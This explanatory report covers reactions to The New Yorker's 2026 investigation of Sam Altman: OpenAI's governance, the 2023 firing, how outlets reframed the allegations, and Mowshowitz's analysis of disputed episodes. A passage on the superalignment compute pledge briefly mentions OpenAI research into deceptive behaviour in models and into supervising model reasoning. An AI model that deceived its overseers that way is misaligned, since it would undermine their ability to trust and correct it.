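# Reactions to The New Yorker's Sam Altman investigation and its consequences for OpenAI

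## What The New Yorker reported about Sam Altman

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of him by Ronan Farrow, known for his reporting on Harvey Weinstein, and Andrew Marantz, a staff writer at the magazine. "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" examined whether the directors, colleagues and business partners who had to rely on Altman's word had found that they could. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing Altman and the company over its change from a charity to a business.

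### OpenAI and its owners

Altman is a businessman, not a scientist. Before OpenAI he ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches young companies. In *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview about the article, Marantz told David Remnick, the magazine's editor, that Altman's particular gift was to ask for regulation when other technology founders waved regulators away. Marantz said Altman's argument that what he was building was frightening turned out to be a very good sales pitch. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI, a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They saw Google as their competitor.

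OpenAI began later in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because Google worked for profit. Its stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine able to do any mental task a person can), benefits all of humanity. A charity could not match Google's salaries, but it could tell researchers that they would be the good guys. Marantz said that Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the article at length, includes a passage in which Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI's articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a binding duty. The founders were already concerned about who could be trusted with AGI. According to the same passage, they feared an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person with sole control of the technology would become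 uniquely powerful.

OpenAI's charity still exists, but it now owns a minority of the business. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and in October 2025 it reorganised both in what it called a recapitalization. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which can pay its shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider other people's interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to further shares, which becomes valuable only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

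The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company's shares, but it appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, reads the terms as also letting the Foundation stop the release of a model on safety grounds. These powers are a strong check on paper, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. After the recapitalization, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, were also directors of the company. OpenAI's reason for the overlap was that separate boards would fragment its governance. That is a fair worry, but the overlap weakens the Foundation's oversight because its directors would mostly be overruling their own decisions.

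The overlap between the two boards has since decreased slightly. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. But by September it had also appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human interests, as a Foundation director who is only an observer on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such director within a year of the recapitalization.

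### The 2023 firing

On November 17, 2023, the small nonprofit board that governed all of OpenAI dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had reviewed his conduct and concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in their duties. They gave no example. The four remaining directors were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

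The decision lasted less than a week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, quit in protest, and Sutskever soon said he regretted his part in the firing, as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman went home and set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account of those days, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives told the directors that the whole management team would leave unless they explained themselves or resigned within thirty minutes. Nearly every employee, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for his return.

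On 21 November the board agreed to rehire him. In the messages OpenAI published about his return, Altman named a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a software executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat; Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost theirs. The following May, Toner gave some of her reasons for removing him in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) covered. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever they raised a concern.

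In another interview about the article, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said the directors who left had asked for an outside investigation as a condition of leaving. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, but that the board had not fired him over concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board.

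Both sides can find support in that summary. In it, OpenAI cleared the directors of bad faith and accepted that their public statement gave their real reasons, but did not say whether Altman had in fact misled the board, as the directors had claimed, which was what most outsiders wanted to know.

OODA Loop (2024) noted at the time that OpenAI had released a summary and not the report. Farrow and Marantz reported that no written report existed because WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally. Farrow contrasted this with the hundreds of published pages from the firm's work on the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". In the Verge interview, Farrow allowed that Altman may have been misinformed.

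### Eighteen months of reporting

Farrow and Marantz spent about a year and a half on the article and spoke to more than a hundred people. Estimates of its length range from 16,000 to 18,000 words. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) describes Altman as a cooperative subject, and Farrow counted a dozen or more conversations with him, many of them during fact-checking. As a result, many of the accusations in the article appear with Altman's response, which is often that he does not remember.

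Much of the story was already known. Fortune (2025) had collected earlier reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, including Sutskever's remark that Altman was not the man to have his "finger on the button" for AGI. Farrow and Marantz added documentary evidence, and they rely mainly on two sets of documents.

Sutskever's memos, which date from the autumn of 2023, concern both Altman and Brockman. They contain about seventy pages of company Slack messages, with personnel documents and his own commentary. Sutskever sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages because, according to the article, he was afraid of what Altman might do. One memo opens with the word "Lying", according to Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'*, a digest of the article's main revelations. People in Silicon Valley had gossiped about the memos for more than two years without seeing them.

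Dario Amodei's notes are older and more private. He kept them over several years at OpenAI, where he led research until 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In the notes he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Sutskever reached a similar conclusion, writing that this kind of behaviour did not make for an environment in which anyone could create a safe AGI.

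The reporters also rejected some claims about Altman. Farrow told Remnick that they had spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life, which people across the industry repeated as common knowledge, and had found no evidence for them. He said Altman's rivals were pushing the rumours, and some dossiers came from intermediaries of Musk, who declined an interview.

### A pattern in place of a proof

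The article's claim about Altman's character is based on what Farrow and Marantz call "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". "Neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun," they wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, and they conceded that a reader might shrug at any one of the alleged deceptions alone. In the modest examples they give from the documents, Altman purportedly offers the same job to two people, tells conflicting stories about who will appear on a live stream, or dissembles about safety requirements. Longer episodes elsewhere in the article concern larger matters, including a disputed promise of computing power for safety research, but the claim does not depend on any single one of them.

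Two examples show the range of Altman's alleged untruths, and the smaller one is about ping-pong. Colleagues recalled that Altman told them in the office he had been a champion player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the building. Altman said he had probably been joking. Farrow told Remnick the story because it was inconsequential, and people who described Altman as untruthful often meant things this trivial.

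The other example, from Amodei's notes, was more consequential. Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei to a meeting and said a senior executive had told him they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying so. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied making the accusation, and Daniela replied that he had just made it. Altman told the reporters that he remembered the meeting somewhat differently and had accused the pair only of "political behavior". Nobody outside that room can settle who is right. The account would carry little weight in court, because there was no recording and the Amodeis now run a competitor.

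The case against Altman is based on a pattern, so it doesn't depend on any single incident. If the ping-pong story really was a joke, the case is almost exactly as strong as before. This would be different if Sutskever's memos had relied on one allegedly forged contract. Altman's defenders could then have refuted the case by showing that the contract was genuine, but until they did, no amount of good conduct elsewhere would have helped him.

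Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking it ten to one against that an executive habitually misleads people, and suppose each awkward episode is twice as likely to happen around a habitual deceiver as around an honest person who is busy and forgetful. One episode brings the odds down only to five to one against. Ten independent episodes multiply the original odds about a thousandfold, to roughly a hundred to one in favour. But if ten people are retelling one quarrel, or have talked each other into a shared view of the executive, their ten stories are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

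The documents from Amodei and Sutskever matter more than the hundred interviews. Amodei had left OpenAI almost three years before Sutskever compiled his memos, and Farrow and Marantz reported that the two were never close friends. Each wrote while still working at OpenAI, before he had a company of his own to promote. This is decent evidence that their accounts are independent, but both were senior figures in disputes over how to run OpenAI, and either may have been building a case against Altman. The number of people making a claim isn't persuasive by itself, since many people also repeated the rumours about Altman's private life.

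Selection is a harder problem, because anyone who has run a large company for years has had thousands of conversations, and reporters who ask a hundred people about his honesty will collect many bad accounts whatever he is like. Ideally, one would compare the accounts of Altman with those of another chief executive. The closest Farrow came was to give an impression. He said that, in an industry that expects exaggeration, he had never met a subject whose truthfulness was almost the only thing people wanted to discuss after leaving the room. Not everyone he and Marantz interviewed agreed, and the article also quotes colleagues who defend Altman and credit him with the company's growth. Readers cannot weigh the evidence for themselves, because they have seen only extracts from the memos.

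By Farrow's account, Altman's general reply is that his trouble comes from wanting to please people and disliking conflict. He says this caused problems earlier in his career and that he has at least partly moved past it, but he does not deny that there is a pattern. One former board member, unnamed in the article, described something similar far more harshly, as a strong desire to be liked combined with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for what deceiving people might lead to. The two accounts differ more over his motive and whether the habit is over than over what happened in the meetings. Farrow leans towards the milder reading. He told Remnick that he did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain, and that Altman often seems to believe what he is saying while he says it.

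The directors in 2023 also found that a pattern is very hard to explain quickly. They reduced seventy pages to "not consistently candid", then stopped taking calls, on legal advice that some of them now consider bad. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, could not get anyone to tell him what had happened. Farrow told The Verge that people who heard the news assumed embezzlement or a sex crime, and when neither turned up, they concluded that the board had nothing. Some of the investors who fought to bring Altman back have since told Farrow that they would have worried more had they known about the complaints.

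## How the press in different countries reported the article

The first news reports mostly summarized the article. Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes were private, so journalists on deadline could do little except choose which parts of the long article to repeat and how much of Altman's side to include.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) appeared on the evening of 6 April and is only a few sentences long. The American outlet opened with doubts among people close to Altman about whether he should run OpenAI. It kept the word "alleged" when describing the memos, but included no reply from Altman and did no reporting of its own.

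In Britain, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* had a harsher headline but more careful text. It drew on Farrow's thread on X and focused on one accusation. According to Farrow, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, but Toner requested the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. IBTimes UK qualified the accusation with "if accurate" and noted that Altman disputes or does not remember several of the events. It also noted that some of the most explosive claims came from former insiders, not from a court or regulator.

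Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* ("Not even the people who work with Sam Altman trust him", 2026) opened with Altman's dealings with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models without limits for warfare and mass surveillance, and Altman wrote in an internal memo that he shared Anthropic's limits. The Italian newspaper reported that he had by then been negotiating secretly with the Pentagon for at least two days. Il Post presented this as evidence of double-dealing and included no defence of his conduct.

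A few days later, Marantz said on the podcast Offline that Altman's defenders would argue that Altman wanted to stop someone worse, probably Musk, from getting the contract (the interview is transcribed in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, 2026). Altman himself had said publicly that the money was not worth the bad publicity and that he was only trying to help. Marantz put the contract at $200 million, while Il Post had put it at $50 billion. Il Post may have confused it with a separate deal between OpenAI and Amazon, which is valued at $50 billion in a passage of the New Yorker article that John Gruber quotes on his website, Daring Fireball.

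Il Post covered Altman's private life more carefully. It reported that his sister accuses him of sexually abusing her when she was a child, that he, his brothers and his mother deny it, and that The New Yorker could not verify the claim. It treated this accusation separately from those about his conduct at OpenAI, which it considered much better supported.

Unlike the outlets that summarized the article, The Information, an American publication that covers the technology business, had news of its own. Its columnist Martin Peers discussed the article together with the outlet's report, a day earlier, that OpenAI's finance chief had doubts about the planned share sale. Peers asked whether OpenAI would change its senior management before going public, and suggested that readers of the article might think the company better off without Altman. He treated Altman's honesty as a problem for investors,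 while Il Post connected it to war and surveillance. Each outlet led with a story it was already following, which probably explains the difference better than nationality does.

### Allegations turned into verdicts

Several headline writers drew a firmer conclusion than Farrow and Marantz did. The technology site Techstrong ran the headline *Investigative Report Labels OpenAI's Sam Altman a Sociopath* and attributed the same charge to the investigation in the text below. In the passages Gruber quotes, the word comes from other people. The unnamed former board member described "almost a sociopathic lack of concern". Aaron Swartz, a programmer who was in the first Y Combinator group with Altman, told a friend "He is a sociopath" not long before dying by suicide in 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Farrow and Marantz chose to print both remarks and bear some responsibility for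 the impression these leave, but neither is a finding by the reporters.

The other example is a sentence from Amodei's notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Techzine, a Netherlands-based site that publishes in English, shortened it to "The problem is Sam Altman" in the headline of *OpenAI CEO under fire* and kept the quotation marks, although Amodei had not written those words. The opening paragraph quoted the sentence correctly but introduced it with "says", as if Amodei had just given an interview. Landes went further in *The Biggest Threat to OpenAI Might Be Sam Altman Himself* and wrote that Amodei "told investigators" this.

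The change of verb affects how much readers should trust the claim. Amodei ran OpenAI's closest rival in April 2026, so a new public attack from him would deserve strong skepticism, while a private note from his years at OpenAI deserves less. "Told investigators" misleads in a different way, because it sounds like testimony to an official inquiry. Techzine did say "wrote" further down the page, but it included no answer from Altman to any of the accusations it listed.

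Il Post and Techzine also reworded Sutskever's remark about who should have a "finger on the button". Il Post used *stanza dei bottoni*, literally "the room with the buttons", a common Italian phrase for the seat of power that has little of the nuclear overtone. Techzine's paraphrase was grander, saying that Altman was not the right person to hold the future of humanity in his hands.

*Dictator and Deceiver*, published in the English edition of the Russian-language outlet ForkLog, told readers that the journalists had "concluded that he frequently lied". Farrow and Marantz had written of "alleged deceptions" and said that they had no smoking gun. ForkLog's reading had some basis, since in another passage Gruber quotes, the reporters wrote in their own voice that most of the people they interviewed shared Sutskever's and Amodei's judgment of Altman. Many readers will finish such an article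 believing that Altman lies, and the headline writer may have done so too. But someone who sees only the headline will take this inference for a reported fact and won't learn that Altman responded. Tom's Guide avoided this problem in a short digest for a general audience. It noted that the agreement between Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memos was "not evidence of wrongdoing", though it did suggest that the concerns had more than one source.

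### The "countries plan"

In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, showed executives how the company might help avert an AI arms race, perhaps through an international body that would coordinate safety. Farrow and Marantz reported that Brockman responded by suggesting the company could instead make money from the rivalry between governments, including China's and Russia's, possibly by having them bid against each other. People at OpenAI came to call this the "countries plan".

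Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman's aim was to set up a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each government would pay because it could not risk being the one that had not, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody paid. Clark said the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". According to the passage Mowshowitz reproduces, executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. They dropped it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman had always given more weight to losing staff than to a possible war between great powers.

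OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging nations to cooperate. According to Marantz on Offline, Brockman said that OpenAI was never going to auction its technology to evil world powers and that he had imagined something more collaborative. Marantz said the reporters had heard of several versions, including one in which countries would hold equivalent AI arsenals so that none dared attack another, as in nuclear deterrence.

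Marantz also said that basically everyone in the room agreed that some version of the plan had existed, but its purpose remains in dispute. The conversation with a donor suggests that the idea went beyond brainstorming, but it does not establish that executives offered the donor an auction rather than some scheme for cooperation. Clark now works for Anthropic, which is a reason to treat his description with caution. The reporters say they also relied on documents from the time, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting nine years ago, but outsiders cannot read them.

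PC Gamer's headline, *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, went on to compare the company to a Call of Duty villain. The comparison was sensational, but "reportedly" and "kicked around" are fair to the evidence. The line under the headline said that OpenAI disputed how seriously anyone had taken the idea, and the text quoted the denial.

Landymore's Futurism article, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, used no such qualifier and included no denial. "Insane" came from one junior researcher, who remembered thinking it during a company meeting. "Horrified" is easier to defend, since Hedley was aghast and others considered leaving. Landymore also wrote that OpenAI dropped the plan "months later", after some employees had threatened to quit. In The New Yorker's article, OpenAI dropped it the same month, and employees had only talked about quitting.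 Together, these small changes make a proposal that collapsed within weeks look like a lasting policy that only a staff revolt could stop.

Farrow and Marantz reported that, in meetings from 2017 on, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Landymore repeated an official's judgment that this was a sales pitch, but again left out Altman's response, which Mowshowitz includes, that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way.

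Futurism had already covered the bidding-war story before The New Yorker's investigation. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* drew on a podcast interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said only that he had heard the story "from multiple people". Farrow and Marantz found participants who described it under their own names, along with records and a reply from Brockman. Landymore's version mentioned the named witnesses but left out the reply.

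### Praise, objections and the charge of unfairness

Kate Klonick, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, interviewed both reporters in mid-April. The introduction to the interview, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), credits the article with "a cohesive narrative with receipts", meaning that documents back up the story. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the article "strong reporting" and said it vindicated his own warnings about Altman. His approval counts for less than Klonick's because he had been making the same case since at least 2024.

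Gruber, who has no AI company to defend, published one of the closest readings of the article. He called it "meticulously researched and sourced", and agreed that it contained no smoking gun and reached no firm conclusion about Altman's honesty. But he had no doubt that Altman is "not a man of great integrity", partly because the colleagues who had worked most closely with Altman trusted him least. He also took Swartz's warning seriously, because he had known Swartz fairly well and had never heard anyone accuse him of lying. That reputation is a reason to believe Swartz meant what he said, but it is weaker evidence that he judged Altman correctly.

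Elsewhere Gruber went well beyond the article. An unnamed senior executive at Microsoft had told the reporters there was a "small but real chance" that people would one day remember Altman as a fraudster like Bernie Madoff. Gruber suggested that Enron would be the better comparison in that case, because it had a real business and lied to investors about its finances. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had done so. He also speculated that a medical leave taken by Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive whom some colleagues had suggested as a successor to Altman, was a cover for pushing her out. He based this only on the timing and her supposed ambitions, and he admitted that he might be wrong.

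Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, made the most specific objection to the reporting. Farrow and Marantz had written that Graham said privately that Altman was removed from the firm because partners mistrusted him, and that Graham once told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham replied on X that nobody had removed Altman. He said that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and would have been content with either choice. As for the quotation, he remembered telling a partner, after Altman had resigned, that Altman had said all the partners were happy, so he was "either out of touch or lying ...". He added that every president of the firm had said the partners were happy.

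If Graham's memory is right, the quotation in the article is broader and more certain than what he said. Gruber was unpersuaded and found it conspicuous that Graham denied firing Altman but never called him honest. The omission is suggestive, but Graham said he was writing to correct a false account of his own actions, which he could do without vouching for Altman's character. The reporters say their version came from several founders and partners and from materials from the time, so the accounts conflict, and neither side's public statements can settle which is right.

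Marantz responded on Offline to the suspicion that the article was a hit piece. He said people were right to watch for competitors who pass damaging information to the press, and that he and Farrow had been especially careful to test any claim that might benefit Google, Anthropic or Musk's company xAI. He also answered readers who wondered whether the reporters had tricked an OpenAI representative into saying that existential safety, the work of making sure that AI does not kill everyone, was "not a thing". Marantz said they had asked the question several times, in different ways, because "safety" can also mean protecting users' privacy or keeping a chatbot polite.

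## Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI #16" and the facts in dispute

Soon after the article appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through it episode by episode in "OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal". He quoted the reporters' wording alongside the denials and often said which version he believed. He also dismissed the policy paper as a PR stunt and mourned a talk show that OpenAI had just bought.

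Mowshowitz answered no to the question in the headline, and added that Altman used to give the same answer. He thought Farrow and Marantz had tried to be even-handed and had mostly succeeded, but he placed their work in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and would have cut a fair number of items.

Mowshowitz was already critical of OpenAI. In *AI #141*, an earlier issue of the newsletter, he had called the company's recapitalization potentially the largest theft in human history, because he thinks the charity gave up far more than it received. He has no money in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and says he turned down a chance to invest in it to avoid bias. Still, readers of his earlier posts could have predicted his "no", so it adds little to the case against Altman.

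Mowshowitz sometimes sides with Altman. He thinks Altman's account of the falling-out with Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, is more accurate than Musk's. The same part of the article describes a private pact from when Altman became chief executive, in which he promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact, but they describe it differently from the reporters. Altman said he took the title only because others asked him to, and Brockman called the promise informal and "purely altruistic". The board was alarmed when it found out, because hiring and firing the chief executive was its job.

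### Bounded distrust

Mowshowitz judged the article to be "fully within the rules of Bounded Distrust". The blogger Scott Alexander explained the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Bounded Distrust*, using the example of a liberal who distrusts Fox News but sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. The liberal believes the report because Fox, despite its faults, would not invent a mass shooting. Mowshowitz's reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, agreed with the core of Alexander's argument, that readers can learn a lot from a source they don't trust if they know which unwritten rules it keeps and what it would lose by breaking them.

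His shorter guide, *How to Bounded Distrust*, lists the rules he thinks news reporters follow. They will not state a checkable falsehood in their own voice or assert a fact without a source. But they may repeat any claim if they attribute it, and they may omit, frame and insinuate as they like. Qualifiers and gaps are therefore informative, because reporters would have made the stronger claim or used more helpful evidence if they could. When Farrow and Marantz concede, after a year and a half of work, that neither set of documents contains a smoking gun, readers can be fairly sure that neither does.

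Inferring facts from what a story leaves out is risky, though. One reader tried the guide on a Reuters story about protesters who stormed government buildings in Brazil. The story mentioned no frightened or injured staff, so by the guide's rules the buildings should have been nearly empty. The reader found a Vox article confirming that Congress had been in recess. But the reader also said the rules seemed to produce another interpretation that would normally look like a crazy conspiracy theory.

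Mowshowitz sometimes infers more than his own rules allow. Farrow and Marantz reported that Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, called Murati after she had left OpenAI to start her own company, and told her he was "concerned about" her "reputation". They described this as an apparent veiled threat. Kushner's representative said the account lacked full context, and Altman said he had not known about the call. Mowshowitz commented that a leader always wants to be unaware of a call like that. Under his rules, readers can infer that the call happened and that the reporters had nothing to connect Altman to it, but anything beyond that is a guess.

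### Computing power for the superalignment team

The dispute with the clearest numbers is over how much compute, the processing power needed to train and study AI models, OpenAI gave its superalignment team. When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, it publicly pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Farrow and Marantz estimated that the pledge could be worth more than a billion dollars. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told them that the team got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

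According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, before it had finished its work. As printed, the company's denial covers only the researchers' belief that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, not the figure of 1 to 2 per cent.

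The two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by the date of the announcement, while the four people described the team's share of the company's compute, presumably at a later date. If OpenAI's total had tripled in the meantime, the promised amount would have been about 7 per cent of the new total. But for it to be only 2 per cent, the total would have had to grow tenfold in about a year. Murati's reported answer also counts against this explanation, because she could have said the hardware was on its way if it had been. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much compute the team used.

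Mowshowitz is angrier about this than about anything else in the article. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", and Mowshowitz objects that employees acted on a promise the company later treated as obviously unrealistic. He admits his anger is partly personal. Someone once offered to fund a company he might start, then called the terms unrealistic after he had given up other opportunities and damaged a friendship over it.

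An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon disputed the impression that the company had abandoned alignment work. He said he was on the alignment team, which he described as one of OpenAI's largest and "most compute rich" research programs. He added that teams usually dissolve for reasons that have more to do with the people than with the work. Asked whether his colleagues worked on existential safety under another name, he said they did so to the same extent as the original superalignment team. His examples were looking for deceptive behavior in models, "confessions" (getting a model to admit what it did wrong) and supervising the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

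Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI does real and worthwhile alignment work. He called most of it "mundane alignment", which improves present systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. He never thought this was a workable way to control superintelligence. If the superalignment team had only ever done this kind of work, he was willing to call it "always fake" in that sense. This is a disagreement about research strategy. Roon may well be right about how much computing power his team has now, but his reply doesn't address whether OpenAI kept its promise in 2023.

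### The merger clause in the Microsoft deal

OpenAI had promised in its charter that if another project shared its values and came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. People at the company called this the merge-and-assist clause. When OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to protect it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision letting Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he told the reporters.

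Amodei says he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei says he then read it aloud, pointing at the text, and finally made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Altman doesn't remember this. Mowshowitz's "correction" was that Altman *claims* not to remember it.

The contract should show whether the provision was there, but not whether Altman lied. Deals of this size produce long documents that change until the last day, and a chief executive could deny a late addition because nobody had told him about it. That would be careless, given that he had agreed to protect the charter promise, but it would not be deceit. It is stranger that he supposedly kept denying it with the page in front of him, and only the people in the room can speak to that. The most important witness is the colleague who confirmed the wording, whom the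 passage does not name. A memory lapse is a weak answer to such a specific story, but an honest man might give the same answer about an argument seven years earlier.

### Holden Karnofsky's vote

Early in his time as chief executive, Altman announced that OpenAI would create a "capped profit" company, owned by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn only up to a limit. Holden Karnofsky, a director at the time, thought the terms severely undervalued the nonprofit and said he could not support them in good faith. According to notes from the time, he voted against them. A lawyer for the board then said his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The official record lists him as abstaining. Farrow and Marantz wrote that his vote was changed "apparently without his consent" and called this a potential falsification of business records.

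OpenAI answered that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and it gave the reporters the minutes, which record an abstention. The minutes are weak evidence because their accuracy is in dispute. The employees' memories are better evidence for OpenAI, but notes taken at the time are usually more reliable than memories from years later. How much more reliable depends on who took them, which is not in the quoted passage. The lawyer's remark suggests a motive for changing the record, but it could also explain an honest abstention, if Karnofsky heard the warning and decided to soften his vote.

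Under Mowshowitz's rules for bounded distrust, readers should notice words like "apparently" and "potential". Here they suggest that the reporters could not establish that someone had changed the vote against Karnofsky's wishes. Mowshowitz nonetheless headed his discussion "This In Particular Is Securities Fraud", though in the text he called it a serious allegation that OpenAI denies. A fraud case would generally need evidence that someone misled people buying or selling securities about something important to them, and a disputed line in the minutes falls far short of that.

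### Altman's departure from Y Combinator

Graham objects to the article's account of how Altman came to leave Y Combinator. According to the passage Gruber reproduces, several partners were so frustrated with Altman by 2018 that they went to Graham, and he and Livingston apparently had a frank conversation with Altman. Afterwards Graham began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. In this account, Altman told some partners that he would give up the presidency and become chairman.

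In May 2019 the firm announced its new president in a blog post, with a note that Altman was becoming chairman. A few months later the note read that he had stepped away from any formal position, and after that it disappeared. A 2021 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman. Altman says that he did not know about the filing until much later, that nobody fired him, and that he did not resist leaving.

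Graham says he and Livingston asked Altman to choose between the two jobs because OpenAI had announced that Altman would run its new for-profit subsidiary. Mowshowitz replied that Graham had misdescribed the article and that his objection did not contradict it. Mowshowitz is right about the sentence on Altman's removal, which reports what Graham said in private. Graham can deny the removal without denying that he once talked that way. But Farrow and Marantz also concluded from interviews and documents that the parting was "not entirely mutual", and that conclusion is hard to defend if Graham really would have been happy for Altman to stay.

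The order of events may be easier to establish than anyone's motives. Graham remembers a partner telling him about the discontent after Altman had resigned, while the reporters place the complaints in 2018, before he left. A dated email could settle the order, and the reporters say they had materials from the time. Graham also told them that he and his colleagues had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", an odd phrase for a choice he says he was relaxed about. Both accounts could still be partly true, because someone who has heard complaints about a president can sincerely offer him a choice of two jobs and still hope he takes the other one.

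### Witnesses who now compete with OpenAI

Many of the people behind these accounts have ties to OpenAI's competitors and might benefit if customers, recruits and investors stopped trusting Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, Clark works there, and Leike joined it after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever and Murati have founded their own AI companies, and Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law.

How much this matters depends on the episode. Without Amodei, the story about the Microsoft clause rests on little more than a contract and an unnamed colleague. The Karnofsky story would depend on the notes and on whether their author was also close to the Amodeis. The superalignment story is better supported, because OpenAI itself published the promise and nobody disputes that it closed the team, although some of the four unnamed people may now work for rivals.

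In the Y Combinator dispute, the known financial interest favours Altman. In May, Gruber (2026) reported that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. The 0.6 per cent figure is uncertain because it came from one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors. Gruber argued that anyone quoting Graham as a character reference for Altman should disclose the stake, though he didn't think it made Graham's opinion worthless. His claim that Graham personally has billions at stake goes beyond his evidence, because he did not show how Y Combinator's owners would divide the money.

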